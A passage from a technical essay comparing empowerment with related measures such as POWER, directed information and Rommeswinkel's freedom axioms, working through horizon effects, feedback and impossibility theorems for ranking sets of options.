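State s ranks higher at a horizon of one step, and t ranks higher at every longer horizon. A change to the environment can also affect empowerment only at longer horizons. In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, Tsiokos (2026) switched on one feature of a small simulated world and found that one-step empowerment stayed the same, while empowerment at two or more steps rose.

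The empowerment of s falls because the agent has to keep moving. If the agent can reliably wait in its starting state, a longer horizon never lowers its empowerment, even when other actions have uncertain outcomes. It can wait for one step and then carry out any n-step sequence with the same distribution of results. The menu for n + 1 steps therefore contains every row of the menu for n steps, so by weak monotonicity its capacity is at least as high.

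Letting the agent wait keeps empowerment from falling between one step and two, but the ranking of s and t still reverses. If the agent could wait in s and in t, but nowhere else along the way, s would have 2 bits of empowerment at one step and 2.32 at two, while t would have 1.585 and 2.81.

Noise can lower empowerment at longer horizons if the agent has to act early. Suppose it must place a toy boat on the left or right side of a stream at the first step and can't touch it again. At each later step, the boat has a 10% chance of drifting to the other side. Empowerment is 1 bit at a horizon of one step, 0.531 at two and 0.320 at three, and it approaches zero as the horizon grows. If the agent could hold on to the boat until the last step, its empowerment would never fall.

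### Requiring all horizons to agree

One way to avoid choosing a horizon is to rank s at least as high as t only if s has at least as much empowerment as t at every horizon. This relation is transitive because the ranking at each horizon is transitive. But it is incomplete, since neither of the states s and t in the table ranks at least as high as the other. It resembles Foster's effective freedom, which requires agreement under every preference on a list rather than at every horizon.

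We could get a complete ranking by averaging empowerment over horizons, but the ranking would depend on the weights. In the example, s ranks above t only if the one-step horizon has more than 77% of the weight. If we average the effective number of options instead of bits, the threshold is 75%.

Empowerment may not approach any value as the horizon grows, as Turner and colleagues point out, so we can't always use its limit. For example, suppose an agent in a hall can enter either of two rooms, each room's only exit leads back to the hall, and the agent can't stand still. Its empowerment in the hall is 1 bit at every odd horizon and 0 at every even one.

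They also object that the choice of horizon is arbitrary and ignores how much the agent discounts the future. Their measure, POWER, averages optimal values over many goals. It uses the discount factor γ instead of a horizon, and it does approach a limit as γ approaches 1. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the limit for the agent in the hall is 7/12.

But POWER is also a family of rankings, one for each value of γ. When γ is close to 0, it ranks s above t (3/4 against 2/3). When γ is close to 1, it ranks t above s (4/5 against 1/2). So the reversal isn't specific to information theory. One state can offer more choice than another soon but less later, so any complete ranking requires a tradeoff between the two.

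### Deciding after the coin has landed

Economists often use "option value" for something narrower than having many options. Burton Weisbrod argued in 1964 that people may be willing to pay to keep a national park open in case they want to visit, even if they never do. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed ten years later that if a decision is irreversible and its consequences will become clearer, waiting has a benefit even for someone who doesn't mind risk, because they can choose after learning more.

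Standard empowerment leaves this out because the agent fixes its whole action sequence at the start. Suppose the agent sees a fair coin Z land on 0 or 1, then presses button 0 or button 1. The final state is 0 if the button matches the coin and 1 if it doesn't, and it does not record how the coin landed.

If the agent must choose a button before seeing the coin, both buttons lead to each final state half the time. The two rows are identical, so open-loop empowerment is zero. If the agent can look at the coin first, it has four policies, or rules for choosing a button.

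| Policy | Final state |
|---|---|
| always press 0 | 0 or 1, at random |
| always press 1 | 0 or 1, at random |
| match the coin | always 0 |
| press the opposite of the coin | always 1 |

Treating each policy as a row of the channel gives an empowerment of 1 bit. If the agent wants a particular final state, looking first also raises its chance of success from 50% to 100%.

This closed-loop menu contains the open-loop one, since a fixed sequence is a policy that ignores what the agent sees. So, by weak monotonicity, feedback never lowers the empowerment measured at the final state. In a deterministic world, feedback doesn't raise it either, because the agent can predict everything it will see and choose its responses in advance. Klyubin and colleagues noted in 2005 that knowing the state of a channel may increase its capacity, and that an agent might gain empowerment by knowing its context.

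There are many more policies than actions, so policies are harder to enumerate. With five actions and ten possible observations, there are 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, policies for a single step.

### What blind plans miss in noisy worlds

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, trained agents to find useful policies instead of listing them all. Each "option" is a policy with a rule for when to stop. The agent picks an option and follows it to a final state. Training increases the mutual information between the option and the final state, so different options come to end in different states.

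To show why this matters, they built a grid world with a narrow corridor joined to an open square. The square has two kinds of cell, alternating like a chessboard. On one kind the agent can safely move only left or right, and on the other only up or down. Any other action, including staying put, sends it to a corner of the corridor, where it is stuck for a long time. Safe moves also fail at random, so an agent that follows a fixed sequence soon loses track of which kind of cell it is on.

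Gregor and colleagues calculated open-loop empowerment exactly for horizons of one to six steps. They compare an open-loop agent to a driver who decides on every turn of the wheel before setting off. Open-loop empowerment is low in the square and falls as the horizon grows, so an agent that seeks it would prefer to stay in the corridor. An agent that observes its position as it moves can cross the square safely, and the trained agent learned options that end in different parts of the square. The square therefore ranks above the corridor when the agent has feedback.

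Another experiment compared trained agents in ordinary grids where a random push follows every step. The open-loop agent used the same learning algorithm but received only the starting and final states. The table gives the information each agent achieved as an effective number of reachable states.

| Grid | Size | Steps | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
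| open | 6 | 12 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| open | 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| open | 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| four rooms | 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| four rooms | 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

Feedback changes the ranking as well as the empowerment values. The open grid of size 10 with ten steps scores higher than the four rooms of size 15 for the open-loop agent, but lower for the closed-loop agent. The two rows have different numbers of steps, however, so they compare whole settings rather than states at one horizon.

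These figures measure what the agents learned to do, which may be less than the capacity. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) found that this learning algorithm has a biased reward in noisy environments and converges to suboptimal solutions. The table therefore gives only a rough idea of how large the difference can be, and the exact calculation for the chessboard world is better evidence that open-loop empowerment can mislead.

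Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) calculated a closed-loop measure directly in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*. In their main example, a robot stands on a small strip of land, joined to a much larger area by a narrow bridge over water. At each step, the wind has a fixed probability of moving the robot to a random neighbouring cell, and falling into the water ends all control.

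Open-loop empowerment dips on the bridge and rises again only after the halfway point, because many fixed action sequences end in the water. A robot that always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest value therefore never crosses. With feedback, empowerment rises steadily across the bridge towards the larger area. The two measures are equal when there is no wind, and the gap between them widens as the wind gets stronger.

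Tiomkin and colleagues' measure, process empowerment, is the most information that the final state can share with the actions and intermediate observations together, rather than simply the capacity of a menu of policies. They acknowledge that it therefore includes some influence of noise as well as the agent's own. They say they chose this form because they could extend a standard capacity algorithm to calculate it.

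Including noise breaks the principle of no choice. If the agent in the coin example has only button 0, the final state always equals the coin, so the agent's earlier observation predicts the final state perfectly. Process empowerment is then 1 bit, although the agent has no choice. Tsiokos includes a check against a similar error, in which treating a schedule the agent doesn't control as an action appears to give the agent 1 bit, when the correct value is 0.

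### Control over the path

Turner and colleagues also object that two states can have equal empowerment at every horizon even though one gives the agent more control over the path it takes. This objection is unrelated to noise.

Two railways can have the same empowerment at every horizon but allow different routes. Suppose that on both, a traveller first chooses between two middle stations, A and B, and then arrives at one of two final stations, X and Y. On the first railway, A leads only to X and B only to Y. On the second, A and B each lead to both. On either railway, the traveller can be in two places after one step and two places after two steps, so empowerment is 1 bit at both horizons. But a traveller who wants to visit A and end at Y can do so only on the second.

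Turner and colleagues suggest fixing this by using the capacity between the agent's actions and the entire sequence of states, or trajectory. The first railway has two possible trajectories and the second has four, so their scores become 1 bit and 2 bits. Klyubin and colleagues had already noted that the whole sequence of sensor readings could replace the final one. *The Journey is the Reward* (2019) also uses trajectories to tell options apart, and recommends this for agents that can't fully observe their surroundings.

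In Turner and colleagues' version, the trajectories come from stationary policies, whose rule for choosing an action depends only on the current state. If these policies are also deterministic, as in the rest of their paper, a finite world has finitely many of them. The score can't fall as the horizon grows, because a longer trajectory contains the shorter one. It also can't exceed the logarithm of the number of policies, so it approaches a limit. For the agent in the hall, the score is 1 bit at every horizon instead of alternating between 1 and 0.

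Turner and colleagues still prefer POWER, because it is based directly on how well the agent can pursue goals.

### Directed information

When actions depend on observations, ordinary mutual information does not measure the agent's influence. If someone opens an umbrella on Tuesday exactly when it rained on Monday, and the probability of rain on Monday was 1/2, her action shares 1 bit of information with Monday's weather but has no effect on it.

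Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, counts only information that flows from actions to later observations. For actions A₁, …, A_T and the states S₁, …, S_T that follow them, it is

I(A → S) = Σ_t I(A₁, …, A_t ; S_t | S₁, …, S_{t−1}).

Each term is the information that the actions up to time t add about the next state once all the earlier states are known. The umbrella contributes nothing, because it doesn't help to predict Wednesday's weather once we know Monday's and Tuesday's. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) give the accompanying conservation law in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*. The mutual information between actions and observations is the sum of the directed information from actions to observations and the directed information from earlier observations to later actions. They credit Capdepuy with using directed information to define closed-loop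 empowerment in 2011, and they start from that definition.

Research in 2026 uses both kinds of definition. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* keeps the open-loop channel to a single future state, while *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* builds on Abel and colleagues' definition. In the measure from the previous section, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues maximise, over all closed-loop policies, the directed information from actions to the whole trajectory. They note that this is never less than open-loop empowerment, because the policies include fixed action sequences and the trajectory includes the final state.

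This version fixes several of the problems above. Its value never falls as the horizon grows, because each further step adds a term that can't be negative. It gives the second railway a higher value than the first, and it gives an agent with only one action 0 bits, as the principle of no choice requires.

The ranking can still reverse as the horizon grows. In the example with s and t, s has three trajectories at every horizon, so its score stays at 1.585 bits. The score of t rises from 1 bit to 2, so t overtakes s at the second step.

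Counting trajectories also rewards movement for its own sake. Suppose a prisoner can pace between two halves of a cell, choosing at each step whether to stay or cross. A free traveller can choose any of eight towns, but must then stay there. Measured by the final state, the prisoner has 1 bit and the traveller has 3, at every horizon. Measured by directed information, the traveller still has 3 bits, but the prisoner gains one bit per step and has 10 bits after ten steps. Allowing only stationary policies would prevent this, because the prisoner would have just three trajectories: staying, crossing once, and crossing at every step. But it would also rule out crossing exactly twice, which a person could easily do.

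The toggle board from the previous section, which scores 9 bits on this measure, is a similar case. Even with feedback or a record of the path, the measure does not separate the differences between trajectories that someone cares about from those that no one does.

### Does any version reward deciding late?

The coin example can test whether a measure gives a higher score to an agent that decides after learning something. The table compares an agent that presses a button after seeing the coin, one that must press before the coin lands, and one that has a single button.

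| Measure | After the coin | Before the coin | One button |
|---|---|---|---|
| open-loop empowerment, final state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| capacity of the menu of policies, final state | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| process empowerment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| directed information, whole trajectory | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| chance of getting the final state it wants | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Only the capacity of the menu of policies distinguishes the agent that decides late from the other two. Directed information is 1 bit for the agent that decides before the coin lands, because the trajectory includes the coin, and someone who sees both the coin and the final state can work out which button the agent pressed. But the agent couldn't have chosen the final state. Directed information distinguished the two railways because it depends on the whole trajectory, and for the same reason it doesn't reflect the value of waiting here.

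The coin is a fact about the world, but people also learn what they want over time. Suppose a traveller will need to reach one of four cities, using one of two road systems. With an early fork, four separate roads leave the starting point, and each reaches its city in two steps. With a late fork, a single road leads to a junction after one step, and each city is one step further.

| Horizon | Early fork (bits) | Late fork (bits) |
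|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2 | 0 |
| 2 steps or more | 2 | 2 |

These values are the same for open-loop empowerment, the capacity of the menu of policies, and directed information. The early fork is never worse than the late fork and is better at a horizon of one step, so it ranks first even if the ranking must hold at every horizon. But if the traveller learns which city she needs only after the first step, she has a 25% chance of being on the right road with the early fork, while the late fork always lets her take the right road.

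The measures don't capture this because they evaluate the agent's choice from the starting point, as if it already knew what it wanted to do. The same is true of POWER, which uses the best policy for a goal fixed from the start. Kreps's person chooses a set first and learns her taste before choosing from it. To represent that here, one has to look at the menu left after the first step, which has one city if the fork is early and four if it is late.

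Agents that seek empowerment usually recalculate their empowerment at every step and move to the neighbouring state with the highest value, as Tiomkin and colleagues describe. If such an agent could take either a direct road or the road to the junction, it would go to the junction, which has 2 bits of one-step empowerment, while a place on a direct road has none. If it could also wait at the junction, it would stay there indefinitely, because choosing a city would reduce its empowerment to zero.

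## Does empowerment escape the impossibility theorems on extending preferences to sets?

Empowerment fails several of the axioms considered so far, but these failures matter little if no ranking can satisfy those axioms together. Since 1984, economists have proved several such impossibility theorems about extending a preference over objects to sets of those objects. Empowerment ranks every menu, so it must violate at least one assumption of each theorem. Whether that is a merit depends on which assumption it violates and why.

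### The Kannai-Peleg theorem

The problem arises in voting when an election can end in a tie and some device then picks the winner from the tied candidates. A voter deciding how to vote has to compare sets of tied candidates, but her preferences cover only single candidates. Kannai and Peleg (1984), in *A note on the extension of an order on a set*, asked what conditions a reasonable extension of her preferences must satisfy. They read "A is at least as good as B" to mean that, whatever reasonable device breaks the tie, the voter would rather have it choose from A than from B. Their first axiom, dominance, says that adding an object better than every member of a set improves the set, and adding one worse than every member worsens it. Their second, weak independence, says that if one set ranks strictly above another, it still ranks at least as high after the same new object is added to both.

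The theorem is that if someone strictly ranks six or more objects by preference, no complete and transitive ranking of all the non-empty sets of those objects satisfies both axioms.

The proof begins with the lemma that, under a transitive ranking that satisfies both axioms, every set ties with the pair of its best and worst members. For a set with at least three members, we start with the best member alone and add the others in descending order, stopping before the worst. Each addition worsens the set, so the best member alone ranks above the set without its worst member. If we add the worst member to both, weak independence implies that the pair ranks at least as high as the whole set. For the other direction, we start with the worst member alone and add the others in ascending order, stopping before the best. Each addition improves the set, so the set without its best member ranks above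 the worst member alone. If we add the best member to both, weak independence implies that the whole set ranks at least as high as the pair.

So a tie between the best and worst of six candidates must be exactly as good as a tie among all six. In *On Some Axioms for Ranking Sets of Alternatives*, Barberà, Barrett and Pattanaik (1984) also derive this restriction from two mild axioms. Barberà and colleagues show that it holds even if dominance applies only when a second object is added to a single one.

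To prove the theorem, number six objects from 1, the worst, to 6, the best, and compare {4} with {2, 5}.

Suppose first that {4} ranks above {2, 5}. If we add 1 to both, {1, 4} ranks at least as high as {1, 2, 5}. The lemma lets us add every number between the worst and the best in each set, so {1, 2, 3, 4} ranks at least as high as {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. But 5 is better than everything in the smaller set, so dominance requires the larger set to rank higher.

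Now suppose that {4} does not rank above {2, 5}. By completeness, {2, 5} ranks at least as high as {4}. Dominance places {4} above {3, 4} and {3, 4} above {3}, so {2, 5} ranks above {3}. If we add 6 to both and fill in the middle again, {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} ranks at least as high as {3, 4, 5, 6}. But 2 is worse than everything in the smaller set, so dominance requires the smaller set to rank higher, and this case leads to a contradiction too.

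The impossibility requires at least six objects, because Bandyopadhyay showed in 1988 that suitable rankings exist for five or fewer. Barberà and colleagues lower this minimum to four by adding an axiom called neutrality, which makes the comparison of two sets depend only on how their members compare with each other.

### Stricter independence and a computer search

Strict independence requires A with x added to rank strictly above B with x added whenever A ranks strictly above B. Barberà and Pattanaik (1984), in *Extending an order on a Set to the power set*, proved that this conflicts with dominance with as few as three objects, even if the ranking is incomplete or intransitive.

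The proof uses three objects, one good, one fair and one bad. Dominance ranks {good} above {good, fair}, and adding the bad object to both puts {good, bad} above the set of all three. Dominance also ranks {fair, bad} above {bad}, and adding the good object to both puts the set of all three above {good, bad}.

Geist and Endriss used a computer to search for more impossibility theorems. They first proved that if axioms of a certain logical form contradict each other for a small number of objects, they also do so for any larger number. For a fixed number of objects, the axioms can be written as a finite formula, and a program called a SAT solver can determine whether any ranking satisfies them. They tested about a million combinations of 20 axioms from the literature on complete uncertainty, with up to eight objects.

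The search took about a day and found 312,432 contradictory combinations. Most add axioms to a smaller contradiction, but 84 are minimal, meaning that dropping any axiom or using fewer objects would remove the contradiction. These 84 include both theorems above and need between three and eight objects. One shows that four axioms contradict each other when there are four or more objects, although a characterisation published in 2000 relied on their consistency.

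All 84 impossibility theorems assume a strict order of preference over the objects, and all but one involve some form of independence. Geist and Endriss explain that most of the axioms require nothing if there is no preference over objects.

### Which assumption does empowerment give up?

An impossibility theorem shows that no ranking can satisfy all of its assumptions, so empowerment must violate at least one. To test empowerment, we have to supply an order of preference over the options in a menu. The table compares empowerment with the indirect-utility ranking, which values a menu by its best option alone.

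| Assumption | Empowerment, certain and distinct outcomes | Empowerment, noisy actions | Best option only |
|---|---|---|---|
| complete and transitive | holds | holds | holds |
| adding a better option improves the set | holds | can fail | holds |
| adding a worse option worsens the set | always fails | always fails | always fails |
| weak independence | holds | can fail | holds |

When outcomes are certain and distinct, any new outcome raises empowerment, so adding a better one does too, as the first half of dominance requires. Independence holds even in its strict form. The only assumption that fails is the second half of dominance, which requires a set's rank to fall when a worse outcome is added. It always fails, because a worse outcome also adds to the count and, by weak monotonicity, adding an option never lowers empowerment.

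Noise doesn't change that, and it can also make the first half of dominance fail. In an earlier example, a robot had a command for each of three rooms, with a 10% chance of ending in each of the wrong ones. A fourth command led to the kitchen or the hall with equal probability. Suppose that reaching the kitchen or the hall is worth 10 and reaching the garage is worth 0. The original commands are then worth 9, 9 and 2 on average, while the fourth is worth 10. The fourth command is better than every option in the original menu, yet adding it leaves empowerment unchanged. Noise can also make weak independence fail, as in the example with the panels of lamp buttons.

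Empowerment also ranks all single-option menus equally, whatever the options are worth, so it doesn't extend any preference. This is enough to rule out dominance. Kannai and Peleg note that for a transitive ranking, dominance implies that {x} ranks above {y} whenever x is better than y, because {x, y} must rank between them.

No ranking that ignores preferences could satisfy dominance. Suppose one person prefers x to y and another prefers y to x. Applied to both people, the first half of dominance ranks {x, y} above both {x} and {y}, while the second half ranks it below both. A single ranking can therefore satisfy at most one half for everyone, and empowerment satisfies the first when outcomes are certain. Requiring the first half for every possible preference amounts to strict monotonicity, because any added option could be somebody's favorite.

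### Escaping the theorem or changing the subject

The voter in Kannai and Peleg's problem can't influence who wins once a tie has occurred, so to apply empowerment we would have to treat the tie as a single action with several possible results. A menu with one action has 0 bits of empowerment, so empowerment ranks all sets of tied candidates equally. This ranking satisfies weak independence, because it contains no strict rankings to reverse, but it violates both halves of dominance. Empowerment therefore doesn't solve the problem that the axioms were written for.

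Empowerment is normally used for opportunity sets, where the second half of dominance is less compelling because the agent can decline a terrible option on a menu, whereas a terrible candidate in a tie may win. The indirect-utility ranking violates this half of dominance for the same reason. If the numbers are the options' values, it ranks {8} and {5, 8} equally. Any measure under which adding an option never makes a set worse also violates it, including POWER and every ranking of the kind Kreps describes.

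The indirect-utility ranking also avoids the contradiction, while faithfully extending the preference over objects and satisfying weak independence. The agent's ability to choose, and to ignore what it doesn't want, is enough. A measure therefore doesn't have to ignore the worth of options, as empowerment does, to avoid the contradiction, and presenting empowerment's consistency as an advantage over measures that include goals would be misleading.

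The theorem matters more if a bad option can harm even an agent that gets to choose. Potoms and Lauwers list temptation, the cost of thinking and limited attention as reasons to reject monotonicity for opportunity sets. They propose a rule that satisfies both halves of dominance. When two sets have equally good best options, the rule ranks higher the set with fewer inferior options. For example, {8} ranks above {5, 8}, which ranks above {0, 5, 8}. Empowerment ranks these three sets in the opposite order.

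Potoms and Lauwers avoid the contradiction by limiting independence to cases where the added option is no better than the best option in either set. Their rule also leaves some pairs of sets unranked. Anyone who accepts their reasons has to make similar concessions, but someone who trusts the agent to decline bad options doesn't.

### Adding worth to the number of options

Suppose someone wants a measure that counts options but also registers harm from bad ones. A simple candidate is the average worth of a set's members plus a small bonus for their number:

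score(A) = average worth of A + 0.1 log₂ |A|,

where |A| is the number of members. With certain and distinct outcomes, the bonus is a tenth of the set's empowerment. The average would suit an agent that is so easily distracted that it picks more or less at random.

If the objects are worth 0, 5, 7 and 8, dominance holds but weak independence fails. Dominance holds because adding an object better than everything in the set raises both the average and the bonus. Adding one worse than everything in the set raises the bonus by at most 0.1 but lowers the average by at least 0.5, and the smallest drop comes from adding 7 to {8}.

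| Set | Score | Score after 0 joins |
|---|---|---|
| {7} | 7 | 3.6 |
| {5, 8} | 6.6 | 4.49 |

The first set leads by 0.4 at the start and trails by about 0.89 at the end. The worthless object makes up half of the first set but only a third of the second, so it lowers the first average much more.

Peter Fishburn pointed out to Kannai and Peleg that independence rules out ranking sets by their average worth. Dominance rules out ranking them by total worth, since adding a worse object still increases the total if that object has positive worth. Kannai and Peleg's theorem is surprising because it excludes every other method too.

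Changing the weight of the bonus doesn't help. For these four objects, dominance holds as long as the weight is below 0.5. At a weight of 6 or more, a larger set always scores higher than a smaller one, and the average only decides between sets of the same size. Independence then holds, even in its strict form, but dominance fails because every extra object improves a set.

No weight can satisfy both axioms, as the lemma shows with only three objects. Under both axioms, {0, 8} would have to tie with {0, 5, 8}, but the set of three always scores higher because it has the higher average and the larger bonus. More generally, a ranking that satisfies both axioms can't reward having more options if the best and worst options stay the same. Adding such a bonus to a measure of worth is therefore incompatible with the two axioms even with fewer than six objects.

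We might instead add the bonus to the worth of the best option, which makes sense if the agent chooses well. This violates the second half of dominance, so the theorem no longer rules out independence, but independence still fails. For example, {7} scores 7 and {0, 5} scores 5.1, but if we add 8 to both, {7, 8} scores 8.1 and {0, 5, 8} scores about 8.16. Both sets now have the same best option, so the larger set scores higher. Ranking sets by their best option alone satisfies weak independence, and so does ranking them by their number of options alone, but ranking them by the sum of the best option's worth and the bonus doesn't.

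### Leaving some pairs unranked

Giving up completeness also avoids the contradiction. Kannai and Peleg describe a ranking in which A is at least as good as B if A's best member is at least as good as B's best and A's worst is at least as good as B's worst. It is transitive and satisfies both axioms.

In the example above, this ranking leaves {7} and {5, 8} unranked, because 8 is better than 7 but 5 is worse. Adding 0 to both sets gives them the same worst member, so the second set now ranks higher, but this doesn't reverse an earlier ranking because there wasn't one.

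Maly (2022), in *Ranking Sets of Objects: The Complexity of Avoiding Impossibility Results*, points out that every transitive ranking of all non-empty sets that satisfies both axioms must agree with this one on every pair that this one ranks. Barberà and colleagues show that this ranking is the only one that satisfies the axioms if we also require neutrality and there are at least four objects.

Allowing incomplete rankings doesn't make room for a bonus for extra options, because the lemma doesn't depend on completeness. For example, {0, 8} still ties with {0, 5, 7, 8}. Allowing them doesn't help with strict independence either, because Barberà and Pattanaik's theorem covers incomplete rankings.

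For opportunity sets, an incomplete ranking can avoid the failure of independence in the last example. Suppose A ranks at least as high as B only if its best option is at least as good and it has at least as many options. Adding the same new option to both sets preserves both conditions, so weak independence holds. Adding a new option improves a set even if the option is worse than those already in it, as someone who values freedom would want. The ranking doesn't compare {7} with {0, 5}, because the first has the better best option and the second has more options, but it places {0, 5, 8} above {7, 8}. This works when outcomes are certain and distinct. With noise, replacing the number of options with empowerment would bring back empowerment's own failures of independence.

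### Ranking only the sets that occur

The theorems also assume that every non-empty subset must be ranked. Suppose an engineer can install any combination of six buttons on a panel and wants to rank all 63 possible panels. Maly reports that if the panel with only the two worst buttons is never available, a complete ranking of the other 62 can satisfy dominance and weak independence. Excluding a panel that contains both the best and the worst button instead would leave the impossibility in place, because the theorem's proof never uses such a set.

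When some sets are missing from the family being ranked, the axioms apply less often. Dominance applies to adding x to A only if the family contains both A and the enlarged set. Independence applies only if the family contains A, B, A with x added, and B with x added. If all the sets in a family have the same number of members, neither axiom applies, so any ranking satisfies both.

Maly, Truszczyński and Woltran (2019), in *Preference Orders on Families of Sets*, studied families of sets with a geographical structure. The elements are places on a map joined by paths, and the family contains only connected sets, in which one can travel between any two members without leaving the set. In one of their examples, research groups share the rooms along a corridor, and each group wants adjacent rooms.

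They prove that dominance and strict independence are compatible for every order of preference over the places exactly when the map has no loops. The two axioms are compatible for at least one order only if the places can be coloured with two colours so that no two directly connected places share a colour.

Replacing strict independence with weak independence allows only slightly more maps. For maps that stay connected when any one place is removed, apart from some small exceptions, the axioms are compatible for every preference only if the whole map is a single loop or has no loop of five or more places.

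If an agent in a maze can wait or move to neighbouring cells, and every move succeeds, the cells it can reach in a given number of steps form a connected set, so these results apply to its reachable sets. In a maze without loops, the two axioms are compatible on those sets for every preference over the cells. A large open floor has many overlapping loops, so some preferences can't be extended to all its connected regions while satisfying both axioms. The axioms may still be compatible on the agent's reachable sets for those preferences, because these sets are only a few of the connected regions.

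In a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, an agent can move left, move right or wait. The cells form 31 non-empty sets, but only five of these are reachable sets at a horizon of one step.

| Starting cell | Reachable set | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2} | 1 |
| 2 | {1, 2, 3} | 1.585 |
| 3 | {2, 3, 4} | 1.585 |
| 4 | {3, 4, 5} | 1.585 |
| 5 | {4, 5} | 1 |

Suppose the person in the corridor prefers higher numbers. Dominance then ranks {1, 2, 3} above {1, 2} and {4, 5} above {3, 4, 5}. Independence applies only to the pair {1, 2} and {4, 5}, since both can gain cell 3. Ranking the starting cells 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 from best to worst satisfies dominance and even strict independence.

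Restricting the family makes it possible for some ranking to satisfy the axioms, but empowerment still violates the second half of dominance, because it ranks {3, 4, 5} above {4, 5}. Empowerment shouldn't satisfy dominance if the agent chooses where to go and can avoid cell 3. The restriction helps someone who wants dominance for a different reason, such as wind determining where the agent ends up.

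In less regular environments, it can be hard to determine whether a suitable ranking exists. Maly proves that this problem is NP-complete for a given family of sets and a given order of preference, so a proposed ranking is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Deciding whether a ranking exists for every possible order of preference is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which is believed to be harder still. If the ranking may be incomplete, dominance and weak independence are always compatible, as Kannai and Peleg's ranking shows. For dominance and strict independence, deciding whether an incomplete ranking exists for every order of preference is coNP-complete, which is believed to be easier than Π₂ᵖ-complete but is still hard in the worst case.

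Particular environments can be easier than the worst case. A maze with 100 cells has at most 100 reachable sets at a given horizon, out of about 10³⁰ subsets. The axioms link relatively few of the reachable sets, so a solver may well find a ranking or prove that none exists. The problem is harder when there are too many states to list. A board with 40 switches has about a trillion patterns, so we would have to describe its reachable sets by rules. Maly shows that the difficulty can grow exponentially when the family of sets is given by a compact circuit instead of a list.

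A ranking found in this way applies to only one environment. If a wall moves or the engineer adds a door, new reachable sets appear, and it may be impossible to extend the old ranking to them consistently. Empowerment avoids this problem because the same formula applies to every menu in every environment. An equally general measure would have to rank all the sets that any environment could produce. With six or more outcomes, the Kannai-Peleg theorem shows that no such ranking can satisfy both dominance and independence.

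## Which axioms lead to empowerment, and which to rival measures?

So far we have tested empowerment against axioms. We can also start with axioms and ask which measure they lead to. One set of axioms, from the literature on freedom of choice, leads to mutual information, the quantity that empowerment maximises. Another, from AI safety, leads to a measure of how well a person could attain many possible goals.

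### Ranking institutions and how people behave in them

Rommeswinkel (2021), in *Measuring Freedom in Games*, imagines a policy maker who must choose between institutions without knowing anyone's utilities. The policy maker knows each institution's rules, which specify the players, their actions and the outcomes that follow. Economists call these rules a "game form". The policy maker also knows how often people in each role behave in each way. Rommeswinkel calls a game form together with these frequencies a "process", and the axioms concern rankings of processes.

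Rommeswinkel's main example is the buses of Montgomery, Alabama, before 1956. When a driver told a black passenger to give up her seat, she could yield or refuse. Nearly all passengers yielded, and the police arrested the few who refused, such as Rosa Parks. A measure that counts options gives the passenger a score of two. Rommeswinkel thinks this conflicts with our intuition that passengers had little freedom, and he treats the rarity of refusals as information about how much they had. Suppose, to simplify, that one passenger in a hundred refuses and that refusing always leads to arrest. The mutual information between her choice and the outcome is then 0.081 bits, while her empowerment is 1 bit.

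The ranking must satisfy six axioms. It must be complete and transitive, and small changes in behaviour must not cause jumps in it. If chance alone decides the outcome, the policy maker must maximise expected utility. Under the Outcome Equivalence axiom, two processes tie if the players' strategies produce the same distributions over outcomes with the same frequencies. Actions that nobody takes therefore make no difference, so the policy maker needn't ask whether the passenger could have built her own vehicle.

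The fifth axiom, Strategy Independence, applies when the policy maker learns that nature, rather than the person, made a choice. For example, the policy maker may learn that genes determine whether people avoid bitter vegetables. If two processes contain the same choice, made with the same frequencies and results, removing that choice from both must leave their ranking unchanged. Suppose a person uses three strategies equally often. In one process they lead to outcomes 1, 2 and 3, and in another to outcomes 1, 2 and 1. The mutual information is 1.585 bits in the first process and 0.918 in the second. If nature turns out to choose between the first two strategies, both processes lose two thirds of a bit, leaving 0.918 and 0.252.

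Under the sixth axiom, Subprocess Monotonicity, improving one part of a game improves the whole, provided that the outcomes of that part can't occur elsewhere. To see why this condition is necessary, suppose the policy maker is indifferent between forcing a passenger to sit and forcing her to stand. Without the condition, we could replace "sit" with "stand" in a choice between the two, and a choice between standing and standing would have to rank as high as the original. Empowerment satisfies independence under a similar condition, that the new option shares no outcomes with the old ones.

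Rommeswinkel proves that a ranking satisfies all six axioms exactly when a certain formula represents it, as long as at least four pairs of outcomes matter for each player. For a single player, in the notation used for empowerment, the formula is

U = Σ p(a) Σ P_a(s) [v(s) + d log₂ (P_a(s)/q(s))].

The first term is the expected worth of the outcome, where v(s) is the policy maker's valuation of s. The second is the mutual information between strategies and outcomes, multiplied by a constant d. With several players, one adds their scores.

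The logarithm comes mainly from Subprocess Monotonicity. If a person chooses between two parts of a game that share no outcomes, and enters the first with probability w, the mutual information splits up as it did in Shannon's rule for groups:

I = h(w) + w I₁ + (1 − w) I₂.

Rommeswinkel's proof reduces the axioms to an equation about splitting choices in this way, and logarithms solve it.

The axioms don't require d to be positive, so a policy maker who dislikes giving people choices could satisfy them all. Adding Pattanaik and Xu's principle of no choice makes v constant, as Rommeswinkel notes, so only mutual information counts. Adding their axiom that a real choice between two outcomes ranks above having no choice then makes d positive.

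The theorem also leaves open which outcomes count as different for a player. In an economic model, Rommeswinkel asks which income tax gives people the most freedom. If only differences in consumption count, a flat tax is best. If only differences in how much people work count, a progressive tax can be better, especially when luck affects individuals' productivity more than the whole economy's. If combinations of work and consumption count, the tax makes no difference. The result depends heavily on which differences are counted, and this has to be decided before any calculation, like the choice of an agent's sensor.

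### From actual behaviour to the best behaviour

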